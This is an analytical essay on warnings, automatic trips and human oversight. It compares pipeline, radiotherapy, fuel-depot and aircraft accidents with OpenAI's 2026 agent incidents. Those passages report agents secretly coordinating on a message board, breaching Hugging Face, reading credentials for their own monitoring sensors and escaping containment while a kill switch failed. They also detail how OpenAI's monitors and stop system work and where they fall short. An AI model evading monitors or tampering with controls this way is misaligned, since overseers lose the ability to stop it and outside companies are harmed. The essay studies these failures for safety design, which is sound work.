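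Without that knowledge, the incident looked like an ordinary security problem in one service. In two days, the team removed the shared password that agents had been using, blocked the known weaknesses and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Had they known, they might have seen that agents were cooperating to find ways out and could still look for others after the known ones were closed. By July 8 the agents had internet access again and had set up a new message board. WMATA made a similar mistake at Rosslyn, where it replaced the suspect parts but left the underlying fault in equipment elsewhere.

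The repair also removed the most visible evidence, because rebuilding the service cleared the message board as a side effect (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). OpenAI had preserved the old storage, so an investigator could still have found the messages, but only by looking for them.

At Marshall, information about the leak was split between Enbridge and the town. The regional manager was reassured that no one had phoned the company, but people had been calling 911 since 9:25 the previous evening about a strong smell of gas or oil. Firefighters searched with gas detectors, which would barely pick up crude oil unless they were very close to it, and found nothing. Seven more calls came in over the next 14 hours. Dispatchers told callers that the fire department had already responded, and did not contact Enbridge. The NTSB concluded that if the firefighters had found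 the break and called the company, the two restarts might not have happened.

In both cases, somebody needed to collect reports that meant little on their own. A shared log of unexplained agent behavior would have given the July team a reason to connect its incident with the ones in May and June. Such a log has to be short enough that people will read it.

### Pressure to keep operating

The operators had oil to deliver, but there is less evidence that pressure to deliver it kept them running the pipeline. The NTSB's analysis of Enbridge's control center focuses on teamwork, training, procedures and the habit of breaking rules, and nothing in it suggests that anyone ordered the operators to ignore a leak.

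The evidence about OpenAI comes mainly from a New York Times investigation. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the investigation's opening paragraphs. Two employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed.

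If this is accurate, it shows that testing in general was under pressure, but not that the on-call staff felt pressure on June 27. OpenAI also did not intend to release the research model that did most of the damage. Marcus, who had been warning about such an outcome for three years, called for OpenAI's management to be replaced. The emails would better support his call if they had concerned a specific alert that executives chose to ignore.

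Pressure to continue a test can also be hard to find in records, because the test continues by default without anyone ordering it. A person who wants to stop it has to explain why.

Outsiders have not been able to establish which OpenAI staff made which decisions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents at OpenAI's invitation but did not cover the company's own investigation process, so the account of the staff's decisions comes largely from OpenAI. Legal inquiries may reveal more. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

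It is also unclear who could have overruled the on-call staff. OpenAI has since adopted a rule for when responders should pause a run, and plans to specify who may pause or end one. These changes suggest responsibilities were vague before, though a company might make the same changes after any serious incident.

### The hindsight objection

Knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who had been told the outcome rated it as more likely than people who had not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

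A timeline written after an accident encourages this bias because it lists only the warnings that turned out to matter. The engineer on call at OpenAI on June 27 saw one alert, not a series of three leading to a break-in. The day may have been busy, and the engineer may have dealt with dozens of similar alerts that came to nothing. OpenAI concedes only that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

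Stopping also has a cost. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that stopping would prevent, and *C* the cost of a stop, then stopping is worthwhile when

*pL* > *C*.

In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline expert Kuprewicz estimates that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. The two restarts at Marshall released 81 percent of the spilled oil. If they accounted for the same share of the cleanup bill, they cost about $620 million. Even with only a one-in-100 chance that the alarm was real, it would have been worth spending up to $6.2 million on a stop that prevented that loss.

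That figure is probably far too high for a typical alarm, because most real leaks are much smaller. Enbridge's analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls per 12-hour shift, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. If only one call in ten years concerned a rupture as bad as Marshall, stopping for every call would pay for itself only if each stop cost less than about $20,000 to $50,000. Line 6B carried almost 12 million gallons a day, so a long stop could well cost more. The objection is therefore a good one against stopping the pipeline for every leak alarm.

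By 5 a.m. Enbridge's staff had much more evidence than an alarm. They had pumped for an hour with almost no pressure beyond Marshall, and most of the oil had not arrived. Under the company's own procedures, a gap of more than 10 percent between the oil going in and the oil coming out counted as a confirmed leak. Earlier alarms are a poor defense of the restarts, because the useful comparison is with occasions when all of these signs appeared together. The night operator said he had never seen anything like it.

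Checking would also have taken little effort. The line was already shut down, and Enbridge had a maintenance shop in Marshall. After the phone call at 11:17 a.m., an Enbridge employee confirmed within 24 minutes that there was oil on the ground. Somebody could have made the same trip at 5 a.m., or during the ten hours when nobody planned to pump oil.

The night operator and the Sarnia operator both suspected a leak during the restarts. Their doubts are the best protection against hindsight bias, because they voiced them before they knew the outcome. The first analyst's guess at 6:05 p.m. is easier to excuse than the decision to try again the next morning.

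OpenAI's case is harder to judge because OpenAI does not give the number of similar alerts that proved harmless. To assess the decision of June 27, an investigator would need to know:

- how many alerts for network probing the company received in the preceding months, and how many came from cybersecurity tests
- how many of those alerts also involved agents communicating without permission
- what became of each one, and how thoroughly anyone checked
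- how much time and work the company would have lost by pausing each run

Letting the run continue would be easier to defend if careful checks of hundreds of similar alerts had found nothing wrong, but it would look careless if there had been only two or three. Even when *n* independent alerts have all been harmless, the chance that the next one is serious could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. After 100 harmless alerts, that is 3 percent, which may be too high if the possible result is a break-in at another company.

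An investigator could also run a blind test by giving the June 27 alert to security engineers who had not followed the incident. They would have only the information available that day, and the alert would be mixed in with ordinary alerts from the same months. If most of them chose to stop the run, hindsight would not explain the criticism. They should also say which of the other runs they would stop, since a reviewer who stops every run would stop this one even without seeing anything unusual in the alert.

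The objection is weaker for July 5, when the responders had proof that someone had taken control of an internal service. They treated it as a serious incident and restarted the tests two days later. Before restarting, they could have required a search of earlier reports for the same agents or service, which would have taken little effort and might have turned up the message board.

OpenAI's evidence that better monitoring would have helped is weakened by hindsight. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it also says it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at detecting this kind of behavior. A monitor adjusted in this way should do well on the incident it was adjusted for. A more informative test would use runs that played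 no part in the adjustment, and would count both the dangerous runs the monitor missed and the harmless ones for which it alerted someone.

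## Making a warning trigger a safe action by itself

At Marshall and at OpenAI, people read the warnings, but the operation continued until somebody decided to stop it. With a protective function, engineers choose a limit and a response in advance, while they have time to think, and a device carries out the response whenever a reading crosses the limit.

### Interlocks, trips and timeouts

An interlock prevents a dangerous combination of conditions. A microwave oven will not run with its door open, and in many boilers the gas valve cannot open until a fan has cleared the flue. A trip reacts to a hazard that has already begun, for instance by shutting off the gas when the water reaches 95°C.

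A trip removes most of the response chain, because nobody has to be present, notice, understand or decide. The illustrative chain that relied on a caretaker worked 59 percent of the time. If the same detector, which catches 95 percent of hazards, operated a gas valve that closes 99 times in 100, the boiler would shut down safely about 94 percent of the time. The caretaker would still need to find out why the boiler overheated before anyone relights it.

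Some machines need a person at the controls and become dangerous if that person collapses or falls asleep. A dead-man device stops the machine when the operator lets go of a handle or pedal. On January 31, 2003, the driver of a passenger train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack. The weight of his legs apparently held the dead-man pedal down, and the train left the track on a curve at 117 km/h. He and six passengers died.

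A vigilance device requires a fresh action, such as pressing a button, every minute or so, and applies the brakes if none comes. If it prompts the driver every 60 seconds and allows 7 seconds to respond, a driver who collapses just after pressing the button at 117 km/h will travel almost 2.2 km before braking begins. The device therefore protects well on a long straight line but poorly just before a curve. Drivers can also learn to press the button out of habit while thinking about something else.

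A timeout gives a person the first chance to respond, including by canceling a false alarm, and stops the system if nobody does. The designer has to fit the timeout into the time budget. In the earlier example of a boiler that would burst after 20 minutes, the caretaker had 12 minutes between the alarm and the last moment to cut the burner. A 10-minute timeout would prevent the burst with 2 minutes to spare, but a 15-minute one would cut the burner too late.

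### Independence from the controller

A protective function is independent of the controller if no single fault can disable both. This usually requires separate sensors, electronics, and valves or switches. If a boiler's trip is part of the thermostat's program, both stop working when the program freezes. If the trip closes the same gas valve that the thermostat uses, neither can shut off the gas if that valve sticks open.

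Suppose a plant faces a dangerous demand once every ten years, meaning an event that will cause an accident unless a safeguard works.

| Safeguards | Chance that they all fail | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 years |
| Alarm with an operator | 10% | 100 years |
| Automatic trip | 1% | 1,000 years |
| Both, fully independent | 0.1% | 10,000 years |
| Both, with a shared sensor that fails on 0.5% of demands | 0.6% | About 1,700 years |

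The last row assumes that sensor failures come on top of the other failures of the alarm and the trip. The chance that both safeguards fail is then

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.006.

The shared sensor accounts for more than four-fifths of the remaining risk, although it is by far the most reliable part of the arrangement. Even if the trip and the operator never failed, the plant would have an accident every 2,000 years on average, so a second sensor would be a better purchase than a better alarm.

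Protective devices also spend most of their lives doing nothing, so a fault in one can go unnoticed for years. If a trip breaks at a rate of λ per year and technicians test it every *T* years, it is out of action for a fraction of the time equal to roughly

λ*T* ÷ 2.

A trip that breaks once in 50 years and is tested every year is unavailable about 1 percent of the time. If it is tested every five years, that rises to about 5 percent. Both figures assume that the test finds every fault and leaves the trip working.

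An AI agent makes it harder to keep the protective function independent, because the agent can look for that function and interfere with it. On July 19, 2026, OpenAI's agents read stored secrets that included credentials for the sensors of the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI now advises other organizations to assume that models may attack the systems that control them.

### The Therac-25

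The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses that it gave between June 1985 and January 1987. *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later version of the account, notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

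The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a metal target, which a turntable first had to move into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, it went straight into the patient.

An older model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied instead on software running on the same computer that set up the beam. *System Safety*, a teaching page about the case, explains that safe operation then depended almost entirely on the software.

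On March 21, 1986, in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program missed part of any correction made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

The machine fired for less than a second, stopped, and displayed "Malfunction 54". The operator's manual did not explain the number. Another document defined it as "dose input 2", which AECL later said meant a dose that was either too high or too low. The dose display showed only a small fraction of the planned amount because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors. The operator pressed "P" for "proceed", and the machine fired again.

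She would normally have seen the patient on a video screen and heard him over an intercom, but that day the screen was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The first shot had felt like an electric shock to the patient, who died five months later. He was trying to get up when the second shot hit his arm, and he then went to the door and pounded on it.

Pressing "P" was routine. Error messages were frequent and rarely concerned patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After faults that the software classified as serious, the operator had to reset the whole machine, but after a "treatment pause" the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key. The machine allowed this up to five times before it required a reset. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it had paused five times during one treatment, showing "no dose" each time.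 The operator pressed "P" after each of the first four pauses, and the patient received a severe overdose.

The Therac-25 stopped automatically, but only after the harm was done, and it then let the operator continue without learning anything about the fault. After an automatic shutdown, the operator decides whether to restart instead of whether to stop, and if restarting takes one keystroke, the operator hardly has to decide anything. Enbridge's pumping station at Marshall correctly shut itself down, but the staff restarted the line.

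A second accident in Tyler three weeks later is the best evidence that supervision was not the main problem. The same operator was using the same machine, but the intercom had been repaired. She heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, and went in at once. He died within three weeks, because a single shot had already delivered a fatal dose in less than a second, too fast for even the most attentive operator to interrupt.

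The Therac-20 offers a near comparison. A physicist in Chicago found the same error in its software, but there it blew fuses and was a nuisance, because the hardware prevented the beam from turning on in that state.

An estimated probability of failure on demand is only as reliable as the list of failures used to calculate it. AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, with no apparent justification, and otherwise left out software errors. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a switch, modified it and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. The Tyler accidents followed within eight months.

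The final overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, came from a different programming error. Leveson and Turner trace it to a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the program skip a safety check. Fixing the Tyler error would not have prevented the overdose, but a hardware interlock on the turntable could have, even if no one had found the counter error. AECL's eventual repairs included an independent circuit that could shut off the beam after a single pulse.

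However, a hardware backup is not necessarily independent of the software. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

### Buncefield

The tank that overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, had an independent protective device. The Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in Britain, explains in *Buncefield* why the device did not prevent the overflow.

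On the evening of December 10, 2005, gasoline began to flow from a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million liters. Three alarms, set at increasing heights, all relied on the same gauge to measure the level. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck. The level on the screen stopped rising, so none of the alarms could sound, however full the tank became.

Above them was a separate high-level switch, which should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did not operate either. The tank overflowed at about 5:37 a.m., two and a half hours after the gauge stuck, and more than 250,000 liters escaped. The vapor spread to about 360 meters across and exploded just after 6:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one, probably because it was early on a Sunday.

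The switch had a lever that technicians raised to simulate a full tank. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warns that after a test they must return the lever to its correct position and lock it there with a special padlock, or the switch may not work in normal use. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the contractor that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. The design was not fail-safe, because an unsecured lever could fall into the position that disabled the switch. Any periodic test could therefore leave the switch disabled.

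The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Staff often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. A problem with either safeguard made the other more important, but management did not look at the two together. The depot had also kept using the tank for about three months in 2004, knowing that its previous high-level switch was broken.

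The regulators also report that supervisors relied on the alarms to know when to act, and sometimes let a tank fill beyond the first or even the highest of the three. An alarm or trip that staff use as a routine signal is called on far more often than its designers assumed, so it fails more often. A trip that fails once in every 100 uses will fail about once every 1,000 years if it is called on once a decade, but about once every two years if it is called on once a week.

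The control room screen had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. Supervisors could not shut the pipeline from the control room, and had to phone another terminal or use a call point on the neighboring site.

One automatic action did work that morning, but it probably caused the fire. After drivers noticed the vapor, someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the pump for the firefighting water, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. Starting the water makes sense in a fire, but here the alarm was raised because of gasoline vapor, and the safest action would have been to switch nothing on.

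Although a switch had failed at Buncefield, the investigation board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* still calls for overflow prevention that is both independent and automatic. I think the board was right, given that the supervisors missed a reading that stayed flat for two and a half hours. A working switch would have closed the valves. A later version of the gauge could have raised an alarm when the level stayed still during filling, but someone would have had to respond.

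### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began paging staff at any hour for its most severe alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In August 2026, OpenAI was also working on a way to terminate tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

The rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, the responders let the run continue after finding which test was causing the alert. Under the new rule, they would have needed to show that the alert was false to continue. They could not have done so, because agents really were probing the network. This assumes that OpenAI would have classed the alert as severe. Tired responders might also mistake knowing the cause of an alert for showing that it is false, much as Enbridge's analysts did.

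The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, and the agents were reading the stored secrets by 14:43. If staff had been paged immediately, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33. OpenAI says it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, so a page sent at that limit could have moved the deadline to 13:03, still well before the theft. Responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37.

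But an AI agent can do a lot in half an hour. On July 11, agents made a Hugging Face server disclose its credentials at 4:38 UTC and posted them on their shared message board at 5:04, 26 minutes later. A half-hour rule could have allowed this even if it had worked perfectly from the start.

The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that on September 2 shutdown still depended on people. On September 20, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), an alert appeared within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and no one stopped the run manually for about two and a half hours.

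Detection, delivery and presence all worked, and faster than at any point in July. But the run went on for about two hours after a 30-minute limit would have expired. A timeout that acts only when nobody answers can fail here, because a person may press "acknowledge" and then get absorbed in the investigation. It would be safer to let the countdown continue until somebody records a decision to let the run go on and the reason for it. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after this escape. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

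In November the company announced a central stop system. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives its speed as within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the steps:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model doing the work.
2. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the task directly, depending on the risk.
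3. To stop a task, the monitor sends the task's identification number to Control Room.
4. The next time the task asks for more model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the task still has permission, and refuses if not.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because stored permissions take time to expire. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until service returns. Like the track circuit, the system stops when it loses a signal. It covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models.

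Having a warning trigger a safe action automatically is much better than relying on an engineer to answer a page, and in the highest-risk cases it means the system doesn't wait for a person. But this design is only as reliable as the monitor that triggers it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide to a similar system in its products, warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. That system reviews actions while the agent continues working, so a quick action may finish before the stop takes effect.

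Cutting off a model's output also does not undo what the model has set up elsewhere. On July 20, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A program that an agent has started on another company's server can keep running without it. Turning off a boiler is mostly enough to make it safe, but turning off an agent with internet access may be only the first step.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

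A protective device that acts on a false reading can create a danger that would not have existed if it had done nothing. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed this way, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had added a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) because the plane's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. If a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push it down. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Although MCAS was a handling aid, it worked like a trip, acting automatically when a reading crossed a limit.

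On the Lion Air plane, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up with the switches on the control column, and MCAS pushed it down again. He countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea.

Boeing's safety analysis had relied on pilots to deal with such a fault and assumed that they would react within about four seconds. The automatic action therefore still depended on a quick human response, in a cockpit full of other warnings. In one of Boeing's simulator sessions, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. Before the first crash, airline pilots had even less information, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

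The pilots could override the system by cutting power to the motor that moves the tail, but an override is a weak safeguard if the operator cannot physically use it. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same plane, cut the power, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but they were flying too fast to turn the manual wheel, and they switched the motor back on.

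A second sensor can reduce false actions, but the result depends on how the designer combines the readings. Suppose each sensor misses 1 percent of real hazards and shows a false hazard on 1 percent of safe occasions, independently of the others.

| Rule for acting | Misses a real hazard | Acts on a false one |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two sensors | 2% | 0.01% |
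| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Shutting down a boiler when either sensor shows overheating is reasonable, since a false alarm only leaves the building cold. In an aircraft, acting on a false warning and missing a real one can both kill people. Using three sensors instead of one makes both errors less likely, which is why designers often pay for a third.

Boeing's revised MCAS compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps retracted. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The limits on force and repetition may matter more than the sensor comparison, because they still help when both sensors are wrong in the same way.

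### Stanislav Petrov

Aircraft designers can at least look for a milder automatic action. But when a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch early on September 26, 1983, no automatic response would have been safe.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow when the satellite warning system showed one American missile and then four more. He reported the warning to his superiors as false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. Ground radar, which works in a different way, showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov said afterwards that he had never been completely sure.

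The evidence doesn't establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often tell the story that way. He could not launch anything. His report would have gone up a chain of command, and his superiors might well have waited for radar to confirm the attack. A single success is also weak evidence of how reliable human judgment would be in the next such case. Another officer could have passed on the warning as real, and Petrov would have been wrong if the missiles had existed.

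The case for keeping a person in the chain is that a retaliatory launch cannot stop missiles already in the air and cannot be called back. If the warning is false, the launch itself causes a catastrophe. Unlike the timeout on a boiler, a timeout here would have to result in no action if nobody responds. Automation is useful for more modest steps, such as comparing the satellite data with the radar before anyone sees a warning of attack.

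### When to bind a warning to an action

These cases differ mainly in the cost of acting on a false warning and in how much harm the action prevents when the warning is true. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is true, *L* the loss that the automatic action would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting when nothing is wrong. A person given the same warning would deal with a real hazard in time with probability *h*, and would act needlessly on a false one with probability *f*. Assuming that the automatic device itself works, it does better than the person when

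*p*(1 − *h*)*L* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*C*.

The left side is the loss the person would have let through, and the right side is the cost of the false stops the person would have avoided.

Suppose one boiler alarm in a hundred is real, a burst costs $200,000, and a needless shutdown costs $300 in complaints and portable heaters. At night the basement is empty, so *h* and *f* are both zero. The left side is $2,000 per alarm and the right side is $297, so the landlord should let the alarm cut the gas. By day a caretaker is on duty who catches nine real faults in ten and recognizes every false alarm. The left side falls to $200, so asking the caretaker first is slightly cheaper. Adding a timeout keeps most of both advantages, because the alarm still cuts the gas if the caretaker is at lunch and doesn't respond.

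The same comparison favors a quick automatic pause for most AI experiments. Developers can usually resume a paused run from a saved copy, while letting it continue may harm another company that never agreed to the risk. The case for pausing is less clear when an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records or adjusting a chemical plant, since stopping could leave things worse than finishing the step. Developers have to work out a safe stopping point for such an agent before they start it.

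For a nuclear launch, *L* is close to zero because launching does not prevent the loss, and *C* is too large to estimate reasonably, so no improvement in the satellites would justify automatic retaliation.

The formula doesn't account for whether the device works, and at Buncefield it didn't. Before a plant reduces its staff because it has a trip, it should test the whole path from sensor to valve, then have a second person check that the test left everything switched on. It should also require more than pressing "P" to restart. At a minimum, someone other than the person who is behind schedule should first have to find the cause of the trip, or at least rule out the dangerous ones.

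Where a full stop is too dangerous or too expensive, a partial one may still be worth automating. A car can begin to slow down while its software is still identifying what is in the road, and a company can block an agent's access to the internet while letting it finish its calculations. Uber's car in Tempe instead suppressed braking for one of the last seconds before the crash.

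## What human oversight needs in order to work

Even with an automatic stop, people have to choose its limits, test it and decide when to restart the system. Where no automatic action is safe, as in the Soviet missile warning bunker, a person has to decide what to do. Lawmakers and companies call this work human oversight, and they often treat it as done once they have named someone to do it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

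Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person is effective in the role only under four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can take an action that changes the outcome.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognize the risk and choose that action.
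- Self-control: the person can decide on the action and carry it out, which someone who is exhausted or drunk may be unable to do.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

Suppose a landlord puts a caretaker in charge of an apartment block's boiler. The alarm rings on the caretaker's phone, and a switch in the basement cuts the gas. The caretaker has 12 minutes to use the switch after the alarm sounds, but lives 25 minutes away.

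This caretaker may know what is happening, be wide awake and want to save the building. That meets three of the four conditions, but the boiler still bursts. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a "pseudo-option" because it only seems to let the person influence the system. One of their examples is a stop button that does not work. The control room screen at Buncefield had a stop button that was not connected.

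Now suppose the landlord installs a gas valve that the caretaker can close by phone. This gives the caretaker causal power, but any of the other three conditions can still fail. The phone may show only "boiler fault", the same message it shows for a weak battery, so the caretaker spends the 12 minutes finding out what is wrong. The caretaker may sleep through the alarm after a double shift. Or the landlord may deduct the cost of every needless shutdown from the caretaker's pay, which would tempt the caretaker to wait for certainty. In each case, an inspector would still find a named person, an alarm and a working stop control.

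Time pressure can undermine two of the conditions at once, because a person with only a few seconds may not understand the warning and may lose the chance to act. Uber's car in Tempe gave its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and by then its operator had no usable information or real power over the outcome.

Overseers' intentions are the hardest condition to observe, and rules can accidentally weaken them. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but that people who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may leave its mistakes uncorrected. If so, the person who wants to continue after a warning should have to do the paperwork, as is effectively the case under OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

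The four conditions come from a synthesis of philosophy, law, psychology and computer science rather than from an experiment. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much is enough for a given job. The list is therefore more useful for finding a missing condition than for certifying that oversight will work.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. This legal category includes certain systems used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must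 be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system through a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

The last two abilities correspond to causal power and self-control, and the first and third to epistemic access. The list hardly covers intentions, although the Act's penalties give companies a reason to comply. Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven because it mixes something as concrete as a stop button with something as vague as understanding a system's limitations. They also point out that it covers interpreting outputs but never mentions inputs. This is a serious omission for automatic control, because the speed-control program at Fort Totten and MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX both acted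 on false inputs. An overseer who understood only their outputs would have had trouble seeing why those outputs were wrong.

The clause on automation bias may achieve little by itself, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. A company could add a paragraph about it to the manual without changing how its staff behave. The clause on stopping is more concrete because it specifies a safe state, but it sets no time limit, so a company might argue that a very slow stop complies. A court could answer that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system that does its damage before it stops.

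Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second checker who repeats the first one's mistake adds little. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

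Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed it. According to the amendment's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
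| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | By August 2, 2030, at the latest |

For machinery, the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. The Act also exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would probably not have covered OpenAI's tests in July 2026 even if it had been in force.

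### Can an overseer make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policy documents on human oversight from around the world and concluded that these policies can do harm. Green cites evidence that people are poor at recognizing when an algorithm is wrong and overruling it only in those cases, so an overseer often leaves the system's flaws in place. But the overseer's presence makes the system look safe, which lets an agency adopt a flawed system that it could not otherwise have defended. Green would require agencies to show that people can oversee a particular system before relying on them to do so.

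Suppose a regulator expects a reviewer to catch nine in ten dangerous errors, and so lets a company replace an old system with one that makes ten times as many. If the reviewer does catch nine in ten, the same number of errors get through as before. If the reviewer catches only three in ten, seven times as many get through, and the old system with no reviewer would have been safer.

Human oversight has worked in some cases. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues of a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a software fault had given some families the wrong risk score. The hotline's staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and they could check it against other information they had about each family. At Rosslyn in 2005, two train operators stopped short of trains that the control system could not detect. Engineers had not designed an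 automatic stop for that fault because no one knew about it.

Giving people only the cases that need them can also help. In research that Sterz and colleagues describe, a program proposes a set of possible answers, built to contain the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has a single answer, the program uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, restricting the choice this way made the joint decisions of the person and the program more accurate.

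The Act does not rely on oversight alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act also has requirements for risk management, data, record keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and that overseers deal particularly with the risks that remain. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, accepts that oversight is a necessary safeguard but argues that the Act makes problematic assumptions about human judgment and access to knowledge.

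These replies are good reasons to keep human overseers, but they don't meet Green's demand for evidence. A regulator can learn very little from the hotline staff's success about whether one reviewer can supervise 500 coding agents. Supporters of oversight should probably accept the demand for evidence, since they could do so without giving up anything important.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

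The four conditions help distinguish deserved from misplaced blame. Sterz and colleagues define a person as morally responsible for an outcome if the first three hold. The caretaker who lives 25 minutes away is not responsible for the burst boiler, but may be responsible for never mentioning the distance. The operator in the second Therac-25 accident at Tyler was not responsible either, because the machine delivered a fatal dose before she could act.

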